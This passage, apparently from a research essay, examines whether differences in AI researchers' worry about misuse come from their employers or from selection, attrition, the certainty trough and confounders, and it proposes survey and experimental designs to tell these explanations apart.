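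Industry may narrow AI research in a similar way. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies that found that AI research was concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies were involved. If a field seldom studies a particular harm, few of its researchers will worry about it, whoever employs them.

### Leaving or objecting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and objecting, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to object first. He also noticed that the people who care most are often the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its best critics.

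Staff departures can change a company's average opinion without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom are very worried about misuse, and each year 20% of the worried and 5% of the others leave. With no new hires, the worried share would fall from 30% to about 27% after one year and 15% after five. A survey of the remaining staff would look like evidence that working at the lab makes people complacent.

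Hiring could raise or lower the share of a lab's researchers who are worried about misuse. Some people join a frontier lab because they are worried and want to work on safeguards, so they may offset the departure of different worried researchers.

Researchers' willingness to speak out affects which views outsiders hear. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that 25% of respondents said they would speak out in the media or online if their organisation took up work on lethal autonomous weapons, slightly fewer than said they would resign or threaten to. Threatening to resign is also a way of speaking out, but it depends on being able to leave, so it carries most weight when rivals want to hire the researcher.

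If the cost of speaking explains the difference between sectors, the gap should be wide in signed statements and narrow in anonymous answers.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people came to trust or doubt the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. Nobody could test the missiles on their wartime routes to the Soviet Union, so the official accuracy figures depended on test flights elsewhere and on assumptions about which results would apply on the wartime routes.

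The engineers who produced those figures knew about the assumptions and had some doubts. Officials and officers who relied on the figures but had not produced them were the most confident. People who were hostile to the missiles or committed to a rival weapon had the greatest doubts. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, preferred bombers and made the missiles' reliability a campaign issue.

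*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) plots uncertainty about a technology against distance from the place where people produce knowledge about it. Uncertainty is fairly high among the makers, lowest among loyal users and backers, and highest among outsiders who reject the technology. MacKenzie offered the curve as a rough pattern that several studies suggested, not as a law.

In AI, the people most certain that a model's safeguards work might be executives, investors and officials who buy models for their departments. The engineers who test those safeguards would be less certain, and critics who want nothing to do with the company would be the least certain. A survey that put engineers and executives into one "industry" category would average out the difference between them.

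O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their data support a related idea, that distance lends enchantment, because, they say, the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain. Their results give this only limited support. They found a wide range of worries among researchers, but that doesn't show uncertainty, since people who each name a different danger could all be sure of their answers.

The public is further from the technology than researchers are, but was less enthusiastic about it. Only 9% of the researchers surveyed by the UCL team thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey. This is consistent with the certainty trough if many members of the public count as alienated outsiders, but not with a simple rule that enthusiasm increases with distance. Company researchers worried more about hype than university researchers did,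 which fits the UCL team's conclusion better, since people who build AI products may see more of the products' failures.

The 2025 interviews appear to conflict with the trough, which predicts that lab staff should have more doubts if they are closest to the technology. Most of the frontier-lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

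Both findings could be right, because they concern different questions. MacKenzie studied confidence that an existing machine would do what its backers promised, while the interviewers asked where the technology was heading. For example, a lab researcher may be sure that next year's model will write better code but quite unsure whether its safeguards will stop a determined hacker.

Closeness also has more than one meaning. The UCL team compared AI researchers with the public, and more than three-quarters of its researchers worked in universities or research organisations. They are insiders compared with the public but outsiders compared with staff at a frontier lab. Lab staff both build the technology and have a stake in the programme's success, so they belong partly at the start of MacKenzie's curve and partly in the dip.

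Doubt about the technology can either raise or lower worry about misuse. A biologist who doubts that a chatbot can help make a virus will worry less about terrorists using it, while a colleague who doubts that the chatbot's safeguards work will worry more. Both are uncertain about the same product, so researchers can't use the certainty trough to predict which sector will be more worried unless they ask survey respondents what they are uncertain about.

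### Differences that only look like effects of the employer

Differences in age, gender, country and specialism can also create a gap in views between employers. Statisticians call such factors confounders. A confounder has a large effect only if it is strongly linked to people's views and differs a lot between employers.

Men and women in Pew's survey differed by 27 points on whether AI would benefit the country, but gender could hardly explain the whole 21-point gap in trust in companies between respondents at universities and those at companies. Even if men and women differed as much over trust, the share of women would have to be 78 percentage points higher in universities than in companies to produce that gap. If it were 10 points higher, gender would account for 2.7 points of the gap.

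Age was more weakly linked to concern about AI. McClain and colleagues found that 17% of experts under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 8% of those aged 45 and over. University respondents were probably younger on average because many were students, which would slightly raise the level of concern measured at universities.

Country of education may matter more than employer. In the 2019 survey, people who took their first degree in China gave Western technology companies an average trust rating of about 1.56 out of 3, compared with 1.16 for those who studied in the United States. That difference is more than three times the difference between university and company researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers who graduated in Asia gave a median extinction estimate of 10%, twice that of researchers who graduated in Europe or North America.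 Pew's experts all lived in the United States, but many could have studied elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how trust varied by employer, holding gender and country constant. On the same scale from 0 to 3, people with company jobs scored 0.05 lower than those without, and people with university jobs scored 0.02 higher. Both figures are well within the margin of error. However, the ratings covered governments, armies and scientific bodies as well as companies. If company staff trusted companies more and governments less, these differences could cancel out.

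Specialism is probably the most important confounder, and the hardest to deal with. In the small survey by Field, AI safety researchers differed from academics and industry staff far more than those two groups differed from each other. A company's staff may look worried about cyberattacks because it hired many security specialists. But employers also assign specialisms, so a job can change someone's views, as when an engineer is moved to the fraud team and starts to worry about fraud.

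Belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming raises the same difficulty. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or control of AI as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. They were also more likely to worry about privacy (5% against 2%) and more in favour of developing AI as quickly as possible. But the question was whether AGI is inevitable, so someone who said yes could still expect it to take 200 years.

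Whether to adjust for the belief that AGI is coming soon depends on when people acquired it. If a researcher already held this belief when she joined a lab, a fair comparison should match her with a professor who shares it. If the lab persuaded her, and that made her more afraid of misuse, matching on the belief would remove part of the workplace effect the study was trying to measure. Some lab participants in the 2025 interviews said that "deep believers" often join from universities, which suggests that at least some researchers held the belief before they joined.

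### Studies that would separate the explanations

The most useful study would ask PhD students about misuse before they look for jobs, then again one and three years later. Suppose that 50% of future company staff and 60% of future academics distrust companies at the start, and that three years later the figures are 39% and 60%. Of the final 21-point gap, 10 points would come from sorting into jobs and 11 from changes after hiring. The team would have to keep surveying people who left their jobs, or departures would look like changes of mind.

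A quicker version could start from the existing UCL survey of 4,260 researchers. If 5% of them have since changed sector and can be contacted again, the study would have answers from before the move for about 213 people.

Stern's method would help test whether researchers choose employers partly because of their views on misuse risk. A study could compare people who had offers from both a university and a frontier lab, separating those who accepted the lab's offer from those who turned it down. Both groups would have had similar opportunities, so a difference in their views before they started work would be good evidence that views influenced the choice.

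Takeovers can change people's employer without their choosing it. When a large company buys a start-up, the staff have a new employer, new customers and perhaps valuable shares. Surveying them before and after the purchase would show whether their views changed, but the results could be hard to interpret because some staff would leave and the company may have bought the start-up for its staff's opinions as well as their skills.

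A lab could test the effect of secret evidence by giving a random half of a group of professors confidential access to an unreleased model and its misuse tests. If their estimates of misuse risk moved towards those of lab staff and the other professors' estimates did not, access would explain part of the gap. The professors would need to be free to choose their own tests, because a lab that picked the examples could sway them in either direction.

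A survey experiment could test whether self-interest affects researchers' views. All respondents would read about the same fraud, but a randomly chosen half would be told that the criminals used their own employer's model, and the other half a rival's. If respondents rated the fraud as less serious when their own employer's model was involved, differences in specialism or access could not explain the result.

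A list experiment could estimate how many researchers withhold sensitive views. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My employer does too little to prevent misuse." If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed a personal answer. If only 18% agree when asked directly, about 12% of respondents are withholding their view. The method needs a large sample. If individual counts typically vary by about one statement, an estimate accurate to within six percentage points would take roughly 4,300 respondents in each sector, about as many as the UCL team had in total.
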